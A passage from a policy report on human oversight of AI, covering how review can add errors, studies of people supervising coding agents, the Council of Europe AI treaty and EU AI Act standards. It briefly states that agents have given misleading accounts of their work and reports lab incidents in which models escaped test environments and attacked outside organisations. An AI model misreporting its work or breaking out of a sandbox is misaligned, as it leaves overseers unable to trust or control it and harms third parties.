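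*Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies that helps reconcile these results. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination brought gains where the AI alone was not better than the people.

### How review can add errors

Whether human review reduces errors depends heavily on how accurate the program already is. Suppose a benefits agency's program makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. Officials review every decision, correcting half of the wrong ones and reversing 3% of the 9,800 right ones. They remove 100 errors but add 294. The agency ends up with 394 errors, almost twice as many as it would have had without review.

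The same officials would do better with a worse program:

| Program's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 294 | 394 |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 285 | 535 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 270 | 770 |

Human review corrects as many errors as it introduces when the program is wrong about 5.7% of the time. Reviewing every decision can therefore reduce errors in an early version of a program, but introduce more than it corrects once the provider improves the program, even though the law and the reviewers have stayed the same.

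It would help if officials were more cautious about reversing decisions. With the program that errs in 2% of cases, they correct as many errors as they add if they reverse about 1% of the right decisions. The agency could also choose which decisions to review. If the program can flag 1,000 doubtful cases that contain half of its 200 errors, the officials correct 50 of those errors and add 27 by reversing 3% of the 900 right decisions. The total falls to 177 errors, and the officials review only a tenth as many cases.

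Some errors also matter more than others. If the 100 corrected decisions had wrongly cut off families' benefits and most of the 294 new errors are small overpayments, the result may be an improvement overall. But the result is much worse than it looks from the total if the new errors fall mainly on one nationality.

Review can be worth having even when it does not reduce the number of errors. Someone who loses her benefits can ask an official for reasons, bring facts that were not in the file, and take the matter to a court, which can question that official. Appeals also find errors more efficiently than blanket review, because people mostly appeal when they think a decision is wrong. If 300 people appeal and half of them are right, the same officials would correct 75 errors and add four or five. Appeals do little for people who cannot afford to appeal or never learn that they can. And if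 the official is there only to sign, the agency may blame her for a system she had no power to change, which is close to what Green feared.

### Volume, speed and agents that work for hours

Reviewers are limited by time as well as accuracy. An official who handles 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that reviewers who must approve every decision end up rubber-stamping when the volume is high. A supervisor who watches the system and steps in only for exceptions can oversee more decisions, but tends to become less vigilant over time. One who sets the goals and reviews overall results can oversee even more, but sees harm to individuals late.

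The time problem is much worse with AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and use tools such as browsers and code editors. If an agent takes an action every ten seconds for 45 minutes, it takes 270 actions. Someone who spent 20 seconds checking each one would need 90 minutes, twice as long as the agent took. People who have delegated a task to save time are unlikely to check every action.

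Usage data show that people change how they supervise AI agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most stretches of work lasted under a minute, but the longest grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to active monitoring. That is plausible, but the company sells the product, and the data do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Among Anthropic's business customers, people were involved in 87% of the agents' simplest actions but only 67%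 of the most complex ones.

Laboratory evidence on this kind of monitoring is discouraging. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, visibly failed in others, and in the rest passed the automatic checks despite a hidden defect. The researchers had explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

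Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People were also briefly more alert after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, people overseeing an agent that usually works will be inattentive when it makes most of its mistakes.

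Better displays have not solved the problem so far. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking a web-browsing agent. In one test, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order, and the user believed it even though the cart held only two. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tried it found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

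Professionals take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most of the developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. They set limits before starting an agent, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. But they also treated passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct, an assumption that failed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

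Practice may not make overseers better at catching mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseers who approve one request after another stop reading the requests and slowly lose the skills they need to spot a mistake. Agents have also given misleading accounts of their own work, so an overseer who reads only the agent's report may miss problems.

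All this makes Article 14's duties harder to fulfil. People can hardly monitor actions they have no time to read about, and a stop button is useful only if someone notices a problem soon enough to press it. Stopping an agent also does not undo the emails it has sent or the payments it has made. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its platform were irreversible, so people often have time to correct mistakes, but the few irreversible actions may matter most.

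### Making oversight work

An obvious remedy is to test the overseer and the system together. Before a bank uses its loan program, it could put known errors into the officers' queue and measure how many they catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly change. It could then compare the officers and the program working together with each working alone. The test would have to use the normal workload, since officers reviewing ten files will do better than those reviewing 400.

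Testing can also give overseers feedback, which they rarely get. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw how their first three solutions had done and then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%, though practice may explain some of the improvement. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), researchers recorded who made and who caught each error when a person and several AI agents ran three experiments together. In the three experiments, 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections came from the person catching others' errors. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person could notice that a result made no physical sense. An organisation can use records like these to see what its overseers contribute.

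Green proposes moving the main responsibility from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. It could then go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved the plan democratically. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) draws a related conclusion from the Joint Research Centre's experiment and recommends an integrated system with technical measures, training, clear guidance on when to override, and continuous monitoring of results.

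This puts the burden on the people who decide workloads and buy the software. It is slow. A majority may also approve a system that treats a minority badly, so courts and individual rights still matter. It also makes human oversight depend on democratic values, because where citizens cannot safely criticise an agency, the agency can publish a justification and hold a hearing with little risk that anyone will object.

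Overseers also need to be able to stop an AI system without undue risk to themselves. A loan officer who halts one across the whole bank will have to explain the lost business to her manager. She is more likely to halt it if the bank has written down when she should and has promised not to punish her for a false alarm. Mitchell and colleagues suggest further changes to working conditions, such as rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them enough practice to keep their skills.

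Limits on use depend less on people staying alert. A company can prevent an agent from making payments or deleting records without approval, so that reviewers can focus on those few actions. Article 26 sets similar limits on police who search recorded footage for a suspect's face. They generally need authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority within 48 hours, they may not search without a link to a specific crime, threat or missing person, and they may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone. Limits also block some useful work. If no one can supervise a system adequately, the remaining choices are to accept its errors or not to use it.

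### The same clause in two countries

Suppose Arden and Belmar, the imaginary countries from the previous section, both copy Article 14 into law word for word and buy the benefits program with the 2% error rate. Arden's officials review only the 1,000 doubtful cases and have time to read each file. Belmar's officials review all 10,000 cases, spending 72 seconds on each. Arden ends up with 177 errors and Belmar with 394, based on the figures above. Belmar could still truthfully tell an international meeting that it has more human oversight than Arden, because a person reviews every decision.

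A foreign inspector can check the software's override function, logs and instructions, because these are exported with it. The workload, training and job security of the official who uses the software are not, and they would be hard to see from abroad. A country that accepts another's certificate for a product therefore learns that someone can overrule the software, but not whether anyone does.

The EU's rules allow such differences. National law can set aside the two-person check at borders, so a traveller whose face wrongly matches a watch list might have that protection in one member state but not in another. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard in US federal and state policy on government AI. An American and a European official could therefore easily agree on the principle.

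Governments would need to compare how oversight works in practice to find out whether they had agreed on anything more. They could exchange figures, counted in the same way, on how much time reviewers have for each case, what share of decisions they reverse, how many planted errors they catch, and how often anyone has suspended a system. Some governments would refuse because the figures might embarrass them.

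## Common principles and the Council of Europe treaty

Officials who agree on a principle such as human oversight often record it in a common text. Governments first agree on the wording, then each turns it into its own laws and policies, and finally each reports on what it has done or lets others review it. If the wording is vague, two governments can carry out the same sentence in incompatible ways, and without reporting or review, a government can sign the text and do nothing.

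Most international texts on AI are soft law, which governments can adopt quickly because no court can enforce it. The main exception is a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU. Its members spent five years preparing and negotiating the treaty, which has not yet taken effect.

### "Democratic values" in the G20

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Recommendation's principles are addressed largely to "AI actors", the organisations and people who play an active part in building or running AI systems.

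A month later, trade and digital ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, took up the same principles in Japan. Neither China nor Russia had signed the OECD's version, as The Japan Times (2019) noted just before the meeting. The principles the G20 (2019) adopted state that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". The ministers' statement (G20, 2019) records that every member took part, so China and Russia accepted the phrase "democratic values".

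Endorsing the principles committed the G20 governments to little. The ministers called the principles "non-binding", and the duty to respect democratic values falls on AI actors, so a government can endorse it without promising to be democratic. The values given as examples include privacy, equality, fairness and labour rights, but not elections or accountable government. The G20 "supports" only the principles for AI actors and "takes note of" the recommendations on government policy, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a text without endorsing it. At a later meeting, the G20's digital ministers supported both parts, according to the news site Eye of Riyadh, but each country committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities".

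This is an abstract agreement of the kind Sunstein described. Chinese and German ministers could both endorse "democratic values" because they did not have to agree on what a democracy is.

### How the wording on oversight changed

The G20 text calls for oversight safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", which roughly means that a person can decide. It does not specify whether the person decides individual cases or controls the whole system. The OECD revised its principles in 2024, partly in response to AI that generates text and images. The new version is more specific in some places and weaker in another.

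| Subject | G20, 2019 | OECD, revised 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| Stopping a system | No specific clause | People can safely override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm |
| Explaining an outcome | Plain information on the factors and logic, so that people can challenge it | Plain information "where feasible and useful", and information that lets people challenge the output |
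| Democratic values | AI actors should respect them | AI actors should respect them and address disinformation |

The clause on overriding and retiring systems strengthens human oversight of whole systems, but the OECD's current wording is weaker than the G20's on oversight of single decisions. If a bank's AI refuses a woman a mortgage, the G20 wording says she should get plain information about the factors behind the refusal so that she can challenge it. Under the OECD's current wording, she should still get information that lets her challenge the refusal, but the bank could argue that a plain explanation of the model's reasoning is not feasible. That is often true of large models, which is presumably why the OECD added the feasibility qualification.

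UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, took similar ideas to almost every country. Its member states, which then included China and Russia but not the United States, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation's ten principles include human oversight but not democratic values, although respect for human rights is one of its basic values. It defines oversight unusually broadly, to include oversight by the public as well as by individuals, and states that people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI.

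The UNESCO text also opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. China, which runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems, adopted it along with UNESCO's other member states. Its government either reads "mass surveillance" differently from most human rights lawyers or did not expect the text to constrain it.

### Reports, reviews and summit declarations

The OECD reviews how governments carry out its principles. Its digital policy committee had to report after five years and must keep reporting regularly. The 2024 report concluded that governments were implementing the principles and that the principles were a useful reference for national policy. The OECD was judging its own work, however, and a government can do well in such a review by publishing a strategy. The OECD also runs an online database of national AI policies. Officials can use it to see what other governments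 have written, but not to find out whether anyone can get a wrong decision overturned.

The most obvious success is a shared definition of an AI system. Under the OECD's definition, updated in November 2023, an AI system is, in short, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The drafters of the Council of Europe's treaty chose this definition to bring the terminology of different countries together. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova points out in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it also matches the definition in the EU's AI Act. A company can therefore use much the same analysis to decide whether its product counts as AI under the treaty and under the Act.

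A shared definition is like the common reporting form in the game between Arden and Belmar. Once most countries use it, no country gains much by using a different one. Human oversight, by contrast, costs money and slows companies down, so governments have more reason to agree to it on paper and then neglect it.

The G7's Hiroshima process relies on companies to report on their own practices. Its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI dates from October 2023, and the OECD hosts the voluntary reporting framework that followed. Companies answer questions about how they assess risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and their answers are public. Participants include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

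Callegari and Alaamer argue that such reports let companies demonstrate responsible practices where no binding rules exist, and that countries still building AI institutions can follow the shared principles before they regulate. This seems right but incomplete. A health ministry with three people working on AI could learn a lot from reading how a developer tests its models. But the companies describe their own practices, so the ministry cannot tell from a well-written answer whether the tests were any good, and a developer with something to hide can leave it out or not report at all. The G7 leaders' silence at Évian about the process will not have increased the pressure on companies to take part.

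Declarations from the international AI summits involve even less follow-up. In Paris in February 2025, China, India and dozens of other countries endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined to. A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the voluntary closing declaration. The United States had not become more supportive of regulating AI in between, so a longer list of signatories is weak evidence that governments' policies have converged.

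### What the treaty requires

In May 2024, the Council of Europe (2024) adopted a framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This is a binding treaty that sets broad principles and leaves states a lot of freedom in how they apply them. The EU and eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and Mexico, joined the negotiations. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry also took part as observers.

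The treaty is more specific about democracy than the G20 principles. Each state must have measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers, independent courts and access to justice. It must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The explanatory report acknowledges that "democratic institutions and processes" has no agreed definition. But it lists what the term is meant to cover, including free and fair elections, several political parties, independent media, and majority rule that respects minorities, so a one-party state would find it hard to sign the treaty in good faith.

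The treaty is weaker on human oversight than one might expect. Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks", but the words "human oversight" do not appear in the treaty. The explanatory report only encourages states to include human oversight, and its examples of general oversight range from audits and supervisory authorities to ethical guidelines and education programmes. A state could plausibly satisfy Article 8 with an audit scheme, even if no official could overturn a particular decision.

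The articles on remedies give more protection to people affected by AI. Suppose a city uses an AI system to rank applicants for public housing and turns a family down. The state must ensure that the system and the city's use of it are documented, that the family, where appropriate, gets enough information to contest the decision, and that the family can complain to a competent authority. These requirements cover decisions "substantially informed" by AI as well as fully automated ones, so they would still apply if an official clicked "approve" on every ranking.

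The treaty limits these protections to AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and it requires states to provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations do. People in countries with few such obligations would therefore gain less.

States must also have measures to identify, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must consider how severe and likely the harm is, keep monitoring the system, and document what they find. Where appropriate, they should consult people whose rights are at stake and require tests before first use. The treaty has no list of high-risk systems, so each state judges the risks itself. States must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban, but they do not have to ban anything.

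The treaty sets few requirements for how states make AI rules. States must "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI get public discussion "as appropriate". They have a firmer duty to set up or designate independent bodies with enough powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance with the treaty. The independence requirement could mean a substantial change for a country whose AI regulator answers to the ministry that buys the AI.

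Much of the rest of the treaty may change little in countries that already protect these rights. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights. States need only "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so existing laws on discrimination or data protection can count, as can non-binding guidance. This also allows a country with weak laws to overstate the protection they provide.

### Companies, national security and research

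All these duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them, so the treaty still applies if the city in the example hires a contractor to run its housing system. For other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty.

By October 2026, three of the 21 signatories had done so. Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles to companies. Ukraine chose other measures, which the explanatory report allows to be voluntary. If all three put the treaty into practice, a Norwegian bank that scores loan applicants with AI would have to follow rules based on the treaty's principles, while a Ukrainian bank might face only a voluntary code of practice.

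Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish clearly between the two options, because a state that chooses other measures still has a binding duty to address the risks and may not use the choice to weaken its human rights obligations. She has a point in law, but in practice a customer who wants to challenge the Ukrainian bank would have to show that the state had not done enough, which is much harder than showing that the bank had broken a rule.

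National security gets a wider exemption. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The treaty still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. For example, it applies when police use face recognition to find a burglar, but may not apply when they use it to find a suspected foreign agent.

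The difficult cases are in between, such as a protest that a government calls a threat to the state. No body under the treaty can overrule that description. Protesters in most of Europe could still go to the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a separate, much older convention, but those in the United States or Japan have no access to that court.

The treaty also excludes national defence, as the Council of Europe's founding statute does. It excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless developers test a system in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States must, as appropriate, share information about serious risks that emerge from research. But a laboratory training a frontier model would still be mostly outside the treaty until it released the model. The treaty therefore does little to give the public control over AI development,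 as opposed to the use of finished systems.

### Reporting and votes under the treaty

Every state that joins must report on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and companies, first within two years and then periodically. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, which is made up of representatives of these states. It can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty, propose amendments, hold public hearings and help to settle disputes. It cannot fine a state or inspect an AI system, and individuals cannot bring complaints to it.

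How much the reports reveal will depend on their format, which the Conference has yet to decide. Under the treaty, states could list only their laws, or they could report how many people contested an AI-assisted decision, how many succeeded and how long it took, which would show whether the remedies work.

Governments also disagree about votes in the Conference, which has not yet met. The EU handles the treaty on behalf of its 27 member states. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that only the Union will join and directs EU negotiators to seek 27 votes. If all 21 signatories joined and each of the other 20 had one vote, the EU would have 27 of 47 votes, or 57%, enough to win any simple majority vote alone. With a single vote, it would have less than 5% of the total, although its member states make up most of the Council of Europe's members.

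The Conference has to adopt its rules by consensus, so any other member could block the EU's request. If one did, the Council's decision calls for a proposal to let the member states join individually alongside the Union, which could give the EU's side about the same number of votes. Japan or Canada might therefore be joining a body where the Europeans could outvote everyone else. They might mind less because the Conference can only make recommendations and an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it.

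The treaty also allows one reservation, which lets a federal state limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states. This would suit the United States. The treaty would then bind the federal government, which would only have to inform the states of the relevant provisions and encourage them to act. That would leave a large gap, because the states have written much of the country's binding AI law. Any party can also withdraw with three to four months' notice.

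### One ratification so far

The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. On October 23, 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU.

The European Parliament consented to the treaty in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU ratified it on May 15 at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). This counts towards the five required ratifications but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state.

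EU countries such as France and Germany cannot supply the missing ratifications because they are not joining individually. At least three of the four must come from the 15 other European signatories, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, Andorra and San Marino. The fourth could come from the same group or from Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States or Uruguay.

The treaty also has a waiting period of three months after the fifth ratification, and it takes effect on the first day of the next month. If four more signatories ratified on December 15, 2026, the three months would end on March 15, and the treaty would take effect on April 1, 2027.

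Some accounts wrongly report that the treaty is already in force. For example, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gave November 1, 2025 as the date of entry into force and named Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. The register shows no ratification by any of them.

The EU's ratification changes little within the EU, because the Council of the EU decided to carry out the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law. Ratification might make that law slightly harder to weaken. Once the treaty is in force, if the EU repealed its rules for companies, it would have to explain how it was keeping its declaration to apply the treaty's principles to them. But parties may amend these declarations at any time, so the EU could change its own.

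### Whether the exemptions bought signatures

Critics say that the negotiators gave up too much to get countries outside Europe, especially the United States, to sign. The drafts give this claim some support. The first public versions, from June 2022 and early 2023, covered companies directly and included a right to human review and a right of access to relevant records. The July 2023 draft no longer covered companies directly and dropped both rights. The right to human review would have been the treaty's clearest guarantee of human oversight over individual decisions. The July draft still included a right to know when one is dealing with an AI and, where appropriate, an option to deal with a person instead. The final treaty only requires states to seek to ensure that people are told when they are dealing with an AI.

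Stoyanova concludes that these changes lowered the concrete level of protection. She also reports complaints that the involvement of states such as the United States diluted the safeguards and led to the exclusion of civil society. But the drafting sessions were confidential, and in 2025 the treaty's secretariat told her that governments' negotiating positions were not open to the public, so it is hard to establish who asked for what. Citizens cannot find out what their own governments argued for, which is awkward for a treaty on democracy, although Stoyanova notes that this is normal for the Council of Europe.

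The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, welcomed the treaty but had always wanted it to cover private actors. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, published by the American advocacy group CAIDP, quotes the Assembly's regret that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors".

Defenders can reply that a flexible treaty was the plan from early on. A feasibility study from December 2020, before the formal negotiations, set out the advantages of a framework convention: detailed duties might be premature, rigid rules could obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to commit themselves to broad principles. The United States was also not alone in wanting a treaty that reached beyond Europe. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, described international reach as one of the EU's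 objectives.

By itself, the national security exemption is also weak evidence of American pressure, because European governments had their own reasons to want it. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, and the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states.

The results so far give defenders of the treaty's flexible wording little support. Of the 11 outside states that negotiated the treaty, five had signed by October 2026: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru had not. None of the five had ratified, and a signature does not oblige a country to carry out the treaty. Ratification was not quick in Europe either, despite the flexible wording. Still, a stricter treaty might have attracted no outside signatures at all.

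The EU gave up little by accepting weaker terms, because the AI Act applies there anyway. People in countries that have signed but have no AI law of their own may have lost the most. A right to human review in the treaty could have given them something to demand from their parliaments.

Stoyanova nevertheless argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak. States have to apply the treaty consistently with human rights law, and its principles could help develop that law as judges decide cases about AI. This is a serious argument in the case of Council of Europe members, because the European Court of Human Rights can turn a general principle into a ruling against a government. It is less persuasive for Canada or Japan, which the flexible wording was supposed to attract. The meaning of "oversight" in those countries would depend on domestic courts and on the Conference's recommendations,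 which governments may ignore.

The declarations that countries have yet to make about companies will be a better test of the treaty than the number of signatures. If Japan or Canada ratifies the treaty and chooses to apply its principles to private firms, as Norway did, the treaty's flexibility will have brought in a country that a stricter text might have lost. The treaty will have added little to existing soft law if most new members choose other measures and then report mainly voluntary codes.

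## Market rules, technical standards and mutual recognition

A law about what companies may sell in a large market also affects companies whose own governments have agreed to nothing, whereas a treaty binds only the governments that ratify it. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that put AI on the European market, as well as importers and distributors, as the law firm Cooley notes. It can also apply when only a system's output reaches Europe. If an employer in Paris pays a contractor in Manila to rank job applications with AI, the contractor may have to follow the Act even if it sells no software in the EU.

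### How European rules spread

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through the market. Companies adapt their products to strict European rules and then find it easier to follow them everywhere. Other governments may later copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to bear the same costs.

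Bradford listed five conditions for companies to follow one market's rules worldwide. The market must be too big for them to give up, and its regulator must be able to enforce the rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise companies would already meet them. They must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, it must be cheaper to make one version of the product than several.

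The last condition is the most doubtful for AI. Suppose a company could earn an extra €300,000 a year by selling a less careful version of its program outside Europe. If maintaining that second version costs €500,000 a year, the company will sell the European version everywhere. If it costs €100,000, the company will sell both.

Siegmann and Anderljung argued in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that companies are more likely to follow an EU requirement worldwide if it applies early in development. A rule about training data affects the whole model, and few companies would pay to train a large model twice. But a notice telling job applicants that AI will rank them is text that a company can show only in the countries that require it.

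Human oversight requires both features in the product and duties for the organisation using it. Once a company has built logs and an override function for European customers, it has little reason to remove them for anyone else. But the organisation using the system must give overseers training, authority and support, and an employer in Brazil with no European business does not have that duty. The Brussels effect is therefore more likely to spread the tools for oversight than the staff to do it. It also does little for self-government abroad, because the Brazilian employer's job applicants had no vote on the European rules that shaped the system.

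Privacy law, the usual precedent, shows that companies may either extend the EU's rules worldwide or limit their reach. When the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion non-European users from a contract with its Irish company to one with its American company, which took them out of the regulation's reach.

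The evidence from AI is mixed too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. The code's risk assessments cover the whole model, so users outside the EU may also benefit. Meta refused to sign, and its licences had already excluded Europeans from some of its Llama models. Meta restricted where it offered those models instead of changing them, which is the opposite of the Brussels effect.

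There is some sign that other governments are copying the EU. South Korea's AI Basic Act singles out "high-impact" uses, including hiring and lending, much as the EU's AI Act lists high-risk ones. But Korean legislators had worked on AI bills for years, and could have written a similar list independently because they shared the EU's concerns. The EU's high-risk rules have had little chance to change products abroad, because no company has to follow them yet.

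### The timetable and the first test of enforcement

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
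| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Companies had lobbied for the 16-month delay for uses such as hiring, but the official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus also tightened the rules by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

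A less noticed clause could matter as much as the delay. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program first sold on December 1, 2027 could therefore be exempt from duties that would apply to an identical program first sold two days later. This gives companies a reason to launch early, although many AI products change so often that their exemption may not last long.

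The first enforcement test concerns general-purpose models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) covered the European Commission's response in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a December 4 Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

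Both incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, a company could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales under the Act over a model it sells in Europe, but not for what an unreleased model does to a European hospital's computers during a test. Other laws, such as those against hacking, might apply, but they would not give the Commission a say in how the company runs its tests.

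### From a legal duty to a standard

The AI Act states many duties in general terms and relies on technical standards for the details. Article 17, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. A software firm could reasonably be unsure from the article alone how much documentation it needs.

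In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards institutes, for standards on this and other duties. It revised the request in 2025. The organisations' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has five working groups and contributions from over 1,000 experts, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for the committee to cover, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

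EN 18286, the quality management standard, was finished first. The draft, CEN's *prEN 18286*, went out for comment on October 30, 2025. The formal vote closed on June 11, 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication in July. The Commission then had to check the text against the law. It cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

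The citation gives a standard legal force. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must accept that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may comply in its own way, but it must then demonstrate that its way is good enough. Following the standard is voluntary in law, but few companies will want to risk doing without it.

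The presumption of conformity is limited to what the standard covers. EN 18286 can help a firm show that it has proper procedures under Article 17, but it creates no presumption that a recruiter using the firm's program can effectively oversee it, as Article 14 requires. A presumption about oversight needs a separate standard, which is still a draft.

In late 2025 Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, was still referring to a draft that combined human oversight with logging and transparency. By August 2026 oversight had its own draft, prEN 18229-3. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from the German standards institute DIN, divides oversight measures into reviews after the event, interventions triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on how quickly someone must react, what to do if nobody can intervene in real time, overloaded overseers, and the override and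 stop functions that Article 14 requires.

German comments on the draft oversight standard closed on October 7, 2026, according to DIN. EN 18286 took about 50 weeks to get from the start of its enquiry to the Official Journal. If the oversight standard takes as long from its German publication on August 7, the Commission will cite it in late July 2027, leaving companies just over four months before the duties apply. It may take longer, given the committee's record. The standards were originally due in April 2025, and the deadline then moved to August 2026, according to slides from the Council of the EU.

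### What a technical committee can settle

Engineers are good at specifying how to test a stop button, including how fast the system must respond, what counts as a safe state and how to repeat the test. Those details would look odd in an act of parliament and would soon be out of date.

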